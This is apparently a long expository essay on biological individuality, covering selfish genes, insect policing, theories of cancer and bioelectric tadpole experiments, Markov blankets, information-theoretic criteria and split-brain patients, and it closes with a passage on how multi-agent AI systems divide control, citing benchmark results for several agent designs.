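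Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled this process and found that the more a selfish gene affects the individual, the more likely other genes are to suppress it, and the faster the suppressors spread. Selfish genes with only a small effect may escape. But selection then tends to increase their effect, because stronger distortion gives them more copies, and this makes suppression more likely. In the model, the majority of the genome generally prevailed over small groups of cooperating selfish genes, whatever the size of the genome or the mutation rate.

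This would explain why animals usually behave as though all their genes had the same interests, even though many genes could benefit from breaking the rules. Some evidence from nature supports this explanation. In the preprint *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) examined 90 strains of fruit fly and concluded that common suppressors, rather than the loss of the distorter's target sequence, keep it from spreading.

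But some selfish genes are neither suppressed nor able to take over. *Ancient gene drives* discusses gene drives that have stayed at stable frequencies in natural populations, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years. The parliament of genes therefore usually suppresses selfish genes, but not always.

### Policing among bees and wasps

Identical genes can't hold an insect colony together, because its workers are sisters, not clones. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can have sons without mating. Her relatedness to her own sons is 0.5, but her relatedness to the queen's sons is only 0.25. If nothing else mattered, she would pass on more of her genes by replacing one of the queen's male eggs with one of her own.

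Selection can favour honeybee workers that destroy each other's eggs, even though each would gain by laying her own. A worker is half as related to another worker's son as she is to that worker. Because honeybee queens mate with many males, the average relatedness among workers is about 0.30, so a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is about 0.15. She is therefore more closely related to the queen's sons than to most other workers' sons.

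Biologists call this policing. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared its effects in the honeybee and nine species of wasp. They measured how much less often worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid eggs, and dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries. Six of the ten species appear below.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
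|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp (*Dolichovespula norwegica*) | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Among the ten species, those with more effective policing tended to have fewer reproductive workers (a correlation of −0.94). The pattern remained when Wenseleers and Ratnieks corrected for the similarity between closely related species.

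Hamilton's rule helps to explain why policing might discourage workers from laying at all. A honeybee worker's egg is only 1.6 per cent as likely to survive as a queen's, so its average value to the worker is 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.008, compared with 0.25 for a surviving son of the queen. Laying benefits the worker only if the colony loses less than about a thirtieth of one of the queen's sons for each egg she lays. In the paper wasp, whose policing is much weaker, laying would benefit a worker even if the colony lost slightly more than one of the queen's sons per egg. This calculation ignores many details, but it shows how policing can make cooperation the better choice without changing what the worker would gain from a surviving son.

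Wenseleers and Ratnieks wanted to distinguish policing from voluntary altruism, in which workers hold back from reproducing because they are helping close relatives. If altruism were the main reason, fewer workers should reproduce in species with higher relatedness. In colonies with a queen, more workers reproduced in those species (a correlation of +0.82). In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, fewer did (−0.79). Relatedness does seem to encourage workers to hold back, but differences in policing hide this effect when a queen is present.

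The evidence comes from a comparison of ten species, not an experiment. Losing a queen changes much more than policing, since the colony has no new eggs from her to raise. The Norwegian wasp also fits the general pattern poorly, with the same proportion of reproductive workers with or without a queen. Relatedness can't be the whole reason for policing, because hornet workers police very effectively even though, with a relatedness of 0.68, they are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's.

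In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call a worker's restraint in response to policing "acquiescence". Their models confirm that individuals should be less tempted to act selfishly when others are likely to stop them. High relatedness was probably still necessary for workers to evolve. Policing would have become important later, by keeping defectors rare in colonies that already had workers.

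### Three accounts of cancer

Cancer is the best-known case of parts breaking away from a body, but researchers disagree about its basic cause. The usual explanation is selection among mutated cells. A mutation lets a cell divide when it shouldn't or survive when it should die, so the cell's descendants become more common. Further mutations produce variants that grow faster, spread to other organs or escape the immune system. In terms of Price's equation, selection within the body favours the mutants even though bodies with fewer of them do better.

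Levin starts instead from the loss of communication. In his view, a healthy cell works to maintain an organ because electrical and chemical signals connect it to the rest of the tissue. A cell that loses these connections treats the rest of the body as its surroundings, and goes back to dividing and moving to wherever conditions are best for it. Its cognitive light cone shrinks from an organ that may last for decades to a single cell over a much shorter period. The cell's "self" becomes smaller, but the cell is no more selfish than before. Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, go further and call cancer "a dissociative identity disorder" of the body's collective intelligence.

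Bennett's analogy between cancer and an over-constrained collective suggests a third possibility. A cell with intact genes and connections could break away because it couldn't do what the tissue required and still survive.

These accounts can all be partly right. For example, a mutation could make a cell lose contact with its neighbours, and selection could then favour its descendants. But each predicts something the others don't.

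| Account | A prediction of its own | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among mutated cells | The variants that divide or survive best take over the tumour, and drug treatment favours resistant ones | Well supported, including in human cancers |
| Loss of contact with the tissue | Changing signals can make genetically normal cells behave like cancer, or stop cells with a cancer-causing gene from forming tumours | Some support from tadpoles, though changes in contact have had mixed effects |
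| Too many constraints | Connected, unmutated cells break away when no policy suits them all, and return if the demands on them ease | Untested |

Planarians challenge a simple version of the first account. Levin (2024) points out in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* that many of these worms reproduce by splitting and regrowing, so a new worm doesn't start from a single cell. They have accumulated mutations over about 400 million years, and their cells can differ in how many sets of chromosomes they contain. They also have many dividing stem cells, yet they resist cancer.

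Planarians resist cancer despite having many mutations and many dividing cells, which shows that these aren't enough to cause it. But selection requires mutations that give a cell an advantage, and planarians may be good at removing cells with such mutations. Their resistance is a reason to look for other safeguards, which might include electrical communication.

### Changing the voltage in tadpoles

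Levin's group tested the electrical account in embryos of the African clawed frog. The researchers injected the embryos with RNA from oncogenes, which are genes that can cause cancer. Some embryos then developed growths with many features of human tumours, including extra cell division, low oxygen and disorganised tissue. White blood cells gathered around the growths, as they do around many tumours.

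A resting cell is negatively charged inside compared with its surroundings. Hyperpolarising the cell increases this difference, and depolarising reduces it. Chernet and Levin (2013), in *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, found that the places where growths would form were depolarised before anything looked wrong. Adding channels or pumps that hyperpolarised the cells significantly reduced the number of growths.

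The voltage of distant cells mattered too. *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (Chernet and Levin, 2014) describes experiments that put an oncogene in one part of the embryo and a hyperpolarising potassium channel in another. Adding the channel reduced the proportion of embryos with growths by 29 per cent for the oncogene *Gli1* and by 35 or 39 per cent for *Xrel3* (the paper gives both figures). The cells still made the oncogene's protein, but often didn't form a growth.

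Raising the chloride level in the water, which also hyperpolarises the cells, reduced growths from a third oncogene, *KRAS*, by 37.5 per cent. Because results were similar across three oncogenes and two kinds of ion, the effect is less likely to have come from a peculiarity of one channel.

In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* (Chernet, Adams and colleagues, 2016), researchers used light to control the voltage of the cells that carried the oncogene. They gave those cells one of two light-sensitive proteins and exposed the embryos to light for 24 hours. About 31 or 32 per cent fewer embryos developed growths, depending on the protein. When they turned on the light only after growths had formed, 31 per cent more embryos returned to normal than without light. Some growths also disappeared without light, so the treatment increased a recovery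 that could already happen.

These experiments show that a cell with an active oncogene doesn't have to form a tumour, and that distant tissue can affect whether it does. They don't establish that hyperpolarisation works by enlarging the cell's "self". Chernet and Levin traced the effect to butyrate, a small molecule that can slow cell division by changing which genes are active. Voltage affects how much butyrate enters the cell, and experiments with antibiotics suggested that bacteria in the tadpoles produce it. A critic could say that butyrate slows growth chemically, and that collective goals aren't needed to explain the result.

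The experiments also can't test how a tumour evolves over many cell generations. The researchers injected RNA, which cells break down, rather than permanently mutating the cells' DNA. The growths appeared within days, too soon for a long series of mutations and selection.

Other tadpole experiments address Levin's more surprising prediction, that genetically normal cells can start to behave like cancer. When researchers depolarised a particular group of cells, pigment cells elsewhere in the body multiplied, changed shape and invaded blood vessels and soft tissues. According to Levin, all the pigment cells changed in some tadpoles and none changed in the others. Mutations in single cells wouldn't produce this pattern, but a signal reaching all the pigment cells would, whether or not the cells had a collective identity.

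### An unexpected result with gap junctions

*Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) reports that blocking gap junctions, the channels between cells, reduced the number of tumours. If cancer results from cells losing contact, blocking these channels should have caused more tumours. The researchers put *KRAS* on one side of the embryo and a protein that blocks gap junctions on the same side, the opposite side or both.

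| Where gap junctions were blocked | Embryos with growths |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 35% |
| Same side as the oncogene | about 28% |
| Both sides | about 29% |
| Opposite side only | about 19% |

Adding channels that always stay open had the opposite effect when they were on the far side or throughout the embryo, raising the proportion by 6 to 11 percentage points, but made no significant difference when they were only on the oncogene's side. In all five embryos tested, a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions spread from cells with the oncogene into normal tissue, so the growths weren't isolated to begin with.

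To explain this, Chernet and colleagues proposed that the left and right sides of an embryo exchange a signal that restrains cell division. If blocked gap junctions keep one side from detecting the signal, that side produces more of it, which further restrains growth on the other side. With suitable assumptions, the model closely matched the data. For example, it predicted 28 per cent when the blocker was on the same side as the oncogene and 17.5 per cent when the blocker was on the opposite side.

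The close match is weak evidence, because the researchers built the model to explain these results. But the model also predicted that the effect would depend on separating the blocker and the oncogene from left to right, not from back to belly, and a further experiment confirmed this. The results support Levin's claim that signals from distant tissue help control tumours, but contradict the simplest version of his account, in which more contact always means less cancer.

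Bennett's account doesn't necessarily fit better. Cells with fewer connections could be under fewer constraints, but his theory doesn't equate connections with constraints, and a connection may give a cell more options as well as more demands. A proper test would keep the connections the same, make it harder for cells to both meet the tissue's demands and survive, and check whether unmutated cells begin to break away. Easing the demands should then bring some of them back.

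### Evidence from mammals

Mammalian cancer cells are often depolarised too. In *Cancer*, Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies published since 2010, mostly of cell lines, animals and tissue from patients. In one study of human liver cells, cancer stem cells had an average voltage of −7 millivolts, compared with −23 for the controls. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives −60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and −13 for breast cancer cells from patients.

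Healthy cells also change voltage as they divide, and dividing cells are generally less negative than resting ones. Depolarisation could therefore result from rapid division, but Desoyer and colleagues describe evidence that it can also cause it. Depolarisation rearranges charged fats in the membrane, which brings molecules of the K-Ras protein together and activates signals for growth. Hyperpolarising some cancer cells stops them from dividing.

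This mechanism operates inside a single cell, so it supports a role for voltage but does not show that losing contact with other cells causes cancer. The evidence on contact is mixed. The gap-junction study by Chernet and colleagues cites reports that mice lacking one gap-junction protein develop far more liver tumours, and that many human tumours have too few of these proteins. It also cites studies in which breast cancer and melanoma cells used gap junctions to spread. The effect of contact may therefore depend on the tissue and on whether the tumour is starting or spreading.

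Desoyer and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Researchers measure voltage in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, and cells in the same tumour can differ widely. It is also unclear how to turn the findings into a standard treatment. The tadpole results don't transfer directly to mammals. One of the light-sensitive proteins hyperpolarised tadpole cells because the animals live in water with very little salt, but the same kind of protein usually depolarises mammalian neurons.

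Selection among mutated cells remains the best-supported explanation of how tumours change and become resistant to drugs, and Moreddu and Levin accept that selection has this role. The electrical experiments suggest that surrounding tissue can affect whether a cell with a cancer-causing gene multiplies. A useful experiment in mammals would normalise the voltage of a tumour with a lasting mutation and then stop the treatment. If the tumour grew back, the normalised voltage would have been restraining cells that still had a growth advantage. If the tissue stayed normal despite the mutation, Levin's account would have much stronger support.

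### Harm without gain

A part can damage the whole without defecting. Suppose the middle cell breaks in the row of nine that formed a French flag from a chemical gradient, and its level stays at 9 units. The other cells still follow their rules, so the levels become 9, 8, 7, 6, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The broken cell and the four to its right all have the wrong colour, and the red stripe disappears. If the cell on the far right had broken instead, only its own colour would have changed.

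The broken cell leaves no extra descendants, so selection wouldn't make such cells more common. The safeguards against defection work by removing the gain from it, so they have little effect on a part that does harm without gaining anything. The row would need a different kind of protection, such as cells that compare several neighbours and ignore one that doesn't fit.

Neurons are in a similar position because nearly all mature neurons have stopped dividing, so one that behaves differently doesn't leave more copies than another. In Price's equation, the contribution from selection among them is zero. A neuron might live longer by saving energy or getting more nutrients, but it still wouldn't leave descendants. Tumours in the brain usually grow from cells that can still divide, such as glia, the supporting cells of the nervous system, or their precursors. Neurons can contribute to such a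 tumour without benefiting from it. Desoyer and colleagues cite work on patient tissue in which neuronal activity depolarised glioma cells and made them multiply faster.

Moore and colleagues modelled the neuron as a controller. A high penalty on its output could make the neuron do too little for the animal. But the genes that set the penalty reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm, so selection tends to remove settings that harm the animal.

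The main exception would come from the genes, because a selfish gene can spread by changing an animal's behaviour. Neurons might carry out that behaviour, but the gain would go to copies of the gene in the germ line, not to the neurons. Going by Scott and West's model, other genes would usually suppress the effect if it did the animal much harm.

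## When do many parts count as one individual?

A cell can break away from a body only if the body was one individual. A human being seems less obviously one individual once its microbes are included. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, put the number of microbes at 37 trillion, next to 30 trillion human cells. For Bennett, a collective has an identity if at least one policy is correct for all its parts. Other researchers look for cooperation without conflict, a statistical boundary, or a collective whose past predicts its future. A human body, a honeybee colony and a crowd leaving a stadium are good test cases because most people would call the body an individual, would not call the crowd one, and would be unsure about the colony.

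### Cooperation with little conflict

Every organism descends from groups of simpler units that came to cooperate. In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) therefore propose that an organism is a group whose parts cooperate almost unanimously and have hardly any conflicts. They call this quality organismality. *Beyond society* also lists traits that organisms usually have but don't need, such as being in one piece, having a separate germ line, belonging to one species and developing from a single cell, which is one way to secure cooperation.

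Only actual conflict, the kind an observer can see, counts against treating a group as one individual. Queller and Strassmann (2018) distinguish it from potential conflict, which is a conflict of interest. Honeybee workers have different interests over whose sons the colony raises, but policing keeps nearly all of them from laying eggs, so the colony still counts as one individual.

A human body also counts as one individual, although cancer and selfish genes cause some conflict within it. Its low conflict rating may partly reflect a lack of research, since *Multicellularity in animals* describes conflict inside animal bodies as little studied.

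People leaving a stadium have few conflicts, but they don't cooperate much either. If twenty of them stop to lift a car off an injured cyclist, they cooperate closely and without conflict for a minute, so they seem to fit the definition. Either some organisms last only a minute, or the definition needs a condition about time. *Contextual organismality* similarly objects that placing a group at one point on a graph of cooperation and conflict treats the group as static, and that it is more useful to ask which ecological processes strengthen or dissolve it.

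Some biologists judge individuality by the members' interests instead of their behaviour. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, individuality evolves to the extent that the members' evolutionary interests coincide, and organismality is its most extreme form. The two approaches can give different answers, as the honeybee shows. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, colonies with sterile workers evolved only where each queen mated with a single male for life, which made a worker as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. Honeybee queens now mate with many males, so workers' interests must coincide less than their distant ancestors' did, yet very few workers act on their conflicting interests.

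### A boundary made of probabilities

A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside, in the sense that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, the condition is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Suppose the weather is hot or cold with equal probability, a sensor in an animal's skin matches the weather 90 per cent of the time, and a cell deep inside matches the sensor 90 per cent of the time. The cell is in its "hot" state on 82 per cent of hot days and 18 per cent of cold ones, so it carries information about the weather. But once an observer knows that the sensor reads "hot", the cell has a 90 per cent chance of being in its "hot" state whatever the weather, which makes the sensor the blanket between the cell and the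 weather.

Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, divide blankets into sensory states, which influence the inside without being influenced by it, and active states, which have the same one-way influence on the outside. Blankets can also sit inside larger ones. A bee's blanket is her sense organs and muscles, and the other bees are outside it. The colony's blanket might be its foragers, its guards and the walls of the hive, with the bees that stay in the nest inside it. A nurse bee learns about distant flowers only through the foragers.

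In the stadium crowd, people in the middle may learn that an exit has closed only from those at the edge. But if someone in the middle reads about it on her phone, that direct link to the outside makes her part of the blanket. If everyone has a phone, everyone is part of the blanket and the crowd has no interior.

The main objection to this criterion is that a boundary in a model need not be a boundary in nature. Blankets are very easy to find. For example, in the row of nine cells that formed a French flag, each cell set its level to one less than its left neighbour's. If every cell also makes random errors, the history of the middle cell separates the four cells on its right from the four on its left, as the formula requires, but nobody would call the four on the right an individual.

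Statistical separation can also hide a causal connection. If a perfect thermostat kept a room at 20 degrees, the room's temperature would carry no information about the weather, even though heat would still escape through the walls on cold days. Waade and colleagues say that the separation is statistical and not necessarily causal, but they also introduce the blanket as "a causal boundary".

One reply is to make a weaker claim. Waade and colleagues note that researchers can use active inference to model behaviour whether or not they accept the free energy principle, the wider theory that connects it with blankets. On this view, a blanket marks which variables an observer has chosen to treat as input and output. A more ambitious reply requires the system to maintain its own blanket. An animal closes a wound in its skin, but nothing in the row of nine would replace the middle cell if someone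 removed it. This requirement excludes the silly cases, but the formula alone can't show whether a system repairs its boundary, so an experimenter has to damage the boundary and see what happens.

### A group modelled as one agent

If a group has a blanket, a researcher can try to describe the group as a single agent, as Waade and colleagues did using active inference. An active-inference agent has a model of how the world produces its observations, and the model includes an expectation that the agent will get the observations it prefers. The agent reduces surprise by revising its beliefs to fit what it observes and by acting to bring about what it expects.

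The simulated group repeatedly chose among three slot machines. One gave the preferred result 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. A "sensory" member passed each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members, which were active-inference agents that already knew the odds. Each internal member voted for a machine, and an "active" member then picked one at random, with each machine's probability equal to its share of the vote.

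Waade and colleagues then ignored the members and fitted an active-inference model to what the group observed and did, as psychologists fit models to a person's choices. They estimated one number, the action precision α, which measures how consistently an agent chooses the action it considers best. In tests on single agents, the method recovered α reliably between 0 and 1. Above 1, behaviour is so regular that different values of α produce nearly the same choices.

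When all the members had the same α, the group had that α too. When they varied, the group's α was close to their average but rose more slowly. Choosing the option with the most votes, instead of using the random draw, made the group far more precise than its members, especially when it was large. Giving the members different preferences made the group less precise.

Suppose 100 members choose among three machines, and each votes for the best one 60 per cent of the time and for each of the others 20 per cent of the time. If the group follows one vote drawn at random, it chooses the best machine 60 per cent of the time. If the machine with the most votes wins, the group almost always chooses the best one. Part of the group's policy therefore comes from how it combines votes, and studying the members one by one would miss it.

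An observer can also mistake a group of determined agents who disagree for one careless agent. If half of the members always vote for the best machine and the other half want the opposite result, the group will choose the best machine only half the time.

Waade and colleagues arranged the group's Markov blanket by hand, wrote simple rules for the sensory and active members, and picked a task that suited the same type of model at both levels. They describe the result as a proof of principle. It shows that a researcher can compare a group's model with its members' models. A committee that decides by vote would pass the same test, so the result doesn't show that the group is an individual in any further sense.

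The method is harder to apply to animals because nobody knows in advance what the group's model represents. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a model for a school of fish, in which the school as a whole infers which way its surroundings get darker. The hypothesis is that the fish make this inference through their collective movement.

### A past that predicts the future

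Krakauer and colleagues wanted a test that would work even for visitors to another planet who had no idea what its living things looked like. They define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. The approach rests on mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If S is the system, E its environment and n the time step, the three main quantities are

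A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

Krakauer and colleagues use A* for organismal individuality, which measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Colonial individuality, A, measures how much the system's present state improves that prediction for someone who already knows the environment. Environmental determination, nC, measures how much the environment improves the prediction for someone who already knows the system's present state.

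The differences are easiest to see in a system and an environment that can each be only 0 or 1, with equal probability.

| How the system gets its next state | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its present state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies the environment, which is random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It switches when the environment is 1, which is random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It keeps its present state, which always matches a constant environment | 1 | 0 | 0 |

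In the third row, neither the system nor the environment alone predicts anything about the next state, but together they predict it perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues found the same tendency in a richer model with two units. As the combined influence of system and environment grew, organismal individuality mostly disappeared and colonial individuality became more visible.

A coin lying on a table would get the highest score in the first row, because its state today predicts its state tomorrow. Krakauer and colleagues therefore also require robustness. Living individuals tend to have mechanisms that detect and correct deviations, which distinguishes them from things that merely stay the same.

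The formulas also can't be used to find where an individual ends, because A* and A never fall as the system gets larger. Two coins on the same table have an A* of 2 bits, so together they would count as more of an individual than either coin alone, though neither affects the other. Krakauer and colleagues suggest penalising size, but any penalty small enough to include the first coin would also include the second.

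*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule. A group of species counts as an individual if its future is more predictable from its past than that of any of its parts, and if adding another species makes it less predictable. The rule needs a score that can fall as the group grows, such as the share of uncertainty about the future that knowing the past removes. The two coins are no more predictable together than apart by that score, so the pair doesn't count as an individual.

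Finding the best boundary may still be impractical. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. For 20 variables, that is more than a million.

The criterion suits a human body well, because a person's memories, scars and habits today predict a great deal about the same person next year. A honeybee colony also carries its past forward in its comb, stores and brood for much longer than a summer worker lives, but it is less clear which measure should identify it as an individual. In an earlier version of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) predicted that a colony would have a high value of A* − A. In the 2020 version, "colonial" individuality is A itself, so A* − A falls as A rises, and the examples are microbes that depend on constant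 interaction with their surroundings. A beehive may therefore not be a colonial individual in the later sense, and only measurements could settle the question.

Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of time scale is critical, and the crowd illustrates this. Its current movement predicts where it will be in ten seconds, although the position of the exits and the time of the final whistle predict most of this as well. An hour later, the crowd has dispersed.

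| | Human body | Honeybee colony | Crowd leaving a stadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and conflict | Close cooperation, with some conflict from cancer and selfish genes | Close cooperation, with policing | Little of either, apart from brief joint efforts |
| Markov blanket | Skin, gut lining, senses and muscles | Foragers, guards and hive walls | Dissolves as members gain their own links to the outside |
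| Prediction from its own past | Strong for years | Strong for longer than a worker lives | Weak after a few minutes |

The last two rows are rough judgements, not measurements. The criteria agree about these cases, which is reassuring but doesn't show which criterion to use. A biologist could reasonably count gut microbes as part of the individual by one criterion but not by another. A microbe that helps to digest food cooperates with its host, but their interests differ because it can also spread to other people. It lives on the far side of the gut lining, which would put it outside the body's blanket, but including it might improve predictions of the person's health.

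### Does the whole control its parts?

A group could pass all of these tests without controlling anything. Its cooperation, boundary and predictability might just describe what the parts do.

Babcock and McShea argue that wholes direct their parts. In their "field theory", a thing pursues a goal when a larger field around it guides it. For example, a dung beetle leaves a dung pile in a straight line and returns to its course after an obstacle. Its brain makes this possible, but the direction comes from polarised light in the sky. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Similarly, an embryo's cells contain no information about what the whole embryo needs, and have to get it from chemical gradients much larger than a cell.

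In this theory, such guidance counts as agency if the field and the thing it guides are both inside the same individual. More layers of nested fields generally mean more agency. Babcock and McShea accept the odd consequence that a bacterium swimming at random has more agency than one following a food gradient, even though the random swimmer will starve. They also think an ant may be mainly a part of its colony's agency.

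By one definition, A controls B if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B. Control between a field and its cells should then run both ways, since the cells secrete the chemicals that form the gradient. But the effects differ in scale. If one of a thousand cells doubles its output, the total rises by 0.1 per cent, which barely affects the others, whereas doubling the total affects every cell.

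Jessica Flack, who helped develop the information theory of individuality, gives the parts a more active role. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise her view, the parts of a living system form rough summaries of what the system is doing and adjust their behaviour to them. A summary changes more slowly than the details, which makes it a better basis for prediction. For example, the average of 100 independent members fluctuates a tenth as much as a single member. When the parts' summaries converge, a new level of organisation becomes established.

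The quorum in a honeybee swarm fits this description because scouts respond to how many scouts support a site, not to which scouts they are. The swarm's average body temperature is also a summary, but if no bee responds to it, only an observer uses it.

Philosophers call one argument against both views the exclusion argument. It starts from the premise that everything the swarm does is done by individual bees. If a complete list of the bees' positions, movements and nerve signals is enough to explain why the piping began, there is nothing left for the quorum to cause. The same applies to the gradient, which consists of molecules. On this view, only the parts cause anything, and the whole is a convenient summary of them.

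An experiment can't refute this argument, because nobody can change the number of scouts at a site without moving some scouts. But experiments can show whether the summary captures what matters. Suppose the swarm needs 20 scouts. A researcher could replace ten of them with ten others and see whether the piping starts as before. If it always does, then

p(piping | number, which scouts) = p(piping | number)

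This has the same form as the formula for a Markov blanket. Here the number of scouts separates the swarm's decision from the details of its members.

The next step is to create a mismatch between the summary and the facts. The researcher could place scented dummies at a site with only ten real scouts. If the scouts respond as if there were 20, they are using an estimate of the group, as Flack's view predicts. For a chemical gradient, an experimenter could hold the concentration steady from outside while changing the cells that normally produce it. If the other cells follow the imposed gradient, it guides them, but if they keep responding to their neighbours, the gradient was only a by-product.

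The action precision that Waade and colleagues estimated is a summary that no member of the group senses, so a false value for it could not mislead any part of the group. Changing it requires changing the members or the way their votes are combined.

Interventions also help distinguish exact copies, which cannot be told apart by their contents. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) separates individuals by changing one thing and measuring how much information about the change reaches another. By this measure, two identical cells are separate individuals if disturbing one does not change the other.

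### One brain cut in two

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. If individuality depends on connection, this operation should divide one network into two in these "split-brain" patients.

*An information integration theory of consciousness* supports this expectation, arguing that each hemisphere has its own private experience after the operation. The hemisphere that controls speech seems little impaired, while the other loses some abilities and is harder to assess. The theory measures how much information a system integrates as a whole, written Φ. In a simplified model, cutting the connections between the hemispheres replaces one system of high Φ with two smaller ones. The hemispheres still form a larger system with a deeper structure that feeds them both, but its Φ is much lower. This weaker integration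 may explain why feelings such as emotional arousal seem to reach both hemispheres.

Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) disagree. In *Visual integration across fixation*, they studied how patients match things seen on opposite sides of the point they are looking at, and concluded that the operation splits automatic processes but leaves conscious ones unified.

Patients' behaviour gives some support to each side. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who choose one piece of clothing while one of their hands reaches for another. It also reports that they identify with a single body and experience the hand as a nuisance, not as someone else taking control. But usually only one hemisphere can speak, so if the other had experiences of its own, the patients' spoken reports might not include them.

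*Hemispheric disparity theory* describes the puzzle as three statements that can't all be true: each person has one mind, produced by one integrated brain; separated hemispheres have separate experiences; and split-brain patients' experience is largely unified. Roger Sperry, who studied these patients, rejected the third, and others have rejected the second. *Hemispheric disparity theory* rejects the first, and argues that the unity is only apparent even in people with an intact corpus callosum.

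A split-brain patient's hemispheres can still influence each other through the body, so unified behaviour doesn't settle whether the patient is one individual. If one hemisphere moves a hand, the other may see it move. A better test would block such cues, change what one hemisphere sees and check whether the other's responses change. Patients who keep some of the fibres between the hemispheres would be especially informative. If a few remaining fibres were enough to let them compare objects on opposite sides, the number of severed fibres would be a poor guide to how divided the person is.

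The criteria for individuality don't give a single count either. The hemispheres share a body and nearly always cooperate, so together they still count as one organism under Queller and Strassmann's definition. A statistical test might show two separate systems in visual perception and one in emotional arousal. None of these results would show how many subjects of experience there are, because even a complete account of which signals reach which hemisphere wouldn't establish whether a shared signal is felt once or twice.

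## How is control divided when AI agents work together?

Two copies of a language model can be identical yet have no connection while they run, unlike the hemispheres of a split-brain patient, which stay connected through the body. A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads a record of what has happened so far, called the agent's context, and chooses an action, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. The result is then added to the record. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a function from such a history to the next action, which makes it a policy in the standard technical sense.

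A developer who builds a group of agents has to decide whether they have the same weights, what each agent's context contains and which agents can message which others. The developer can also add a coordinator, an agent that divides up the work, checks the results and may overrule the others.

The cells of a body share a genome, much as copies of an AI agent share weights, but gap junctions let the cells' contents mix. Agents with the same weights share dispositions, but if one discovers that a file is missing, the others can't use this information until a message reaches them. The message is also a shortened version of what the sender has in its context. Kim and colleagues call the overhead of this communication the "coordination tax".

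Two copies of a model with identical weights can have different goals, because their goals depend on their instructions as well as their training. For example, a developer can instruct one copy to sell a car for as much as possible and another to buy it for as little as possible. By contrast, two cells with the same genes usually do best, in evolutionary terms, if the same body reproduces.

But an AI agent that exploits the others doesn't multiply within the group as a cancer cell does, because its weights normally stay fixed while it works and its success doesn't produce more copies of it. This kind of conflict is therefore less likely among agents than among cells. That could change if developers trained later models on the records of successful agents, because selection would then favour whatever had made those agents successful.

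### When a group does better than one agent

A single agent with the same information and unlimited time could, in principle, make every choice a group makes. A group therefore needs some advantage to offset the overhead of sending messages, such as searching several places at once or catching mistakes one agent would miss.

Kim and colleagues measured when this happens. They compared five designs:

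- *Single:* one agent does everything.
- *Independent:* several agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- *Centralised:* a coordinator gives the agents parts of the task and checks what they return.
- *Decentralised:* the agents debate with each other for several rounds until they reach a consensus.
- *Hybrid:* a coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages with each other.

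They tested the designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of design, model and task set. Every design had the same tools and instructions and about the same total amount of text to reason in, so a group couldn't win just by using more computation. The table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed, averaged over the models, for five of the six sets.

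| Tasks | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

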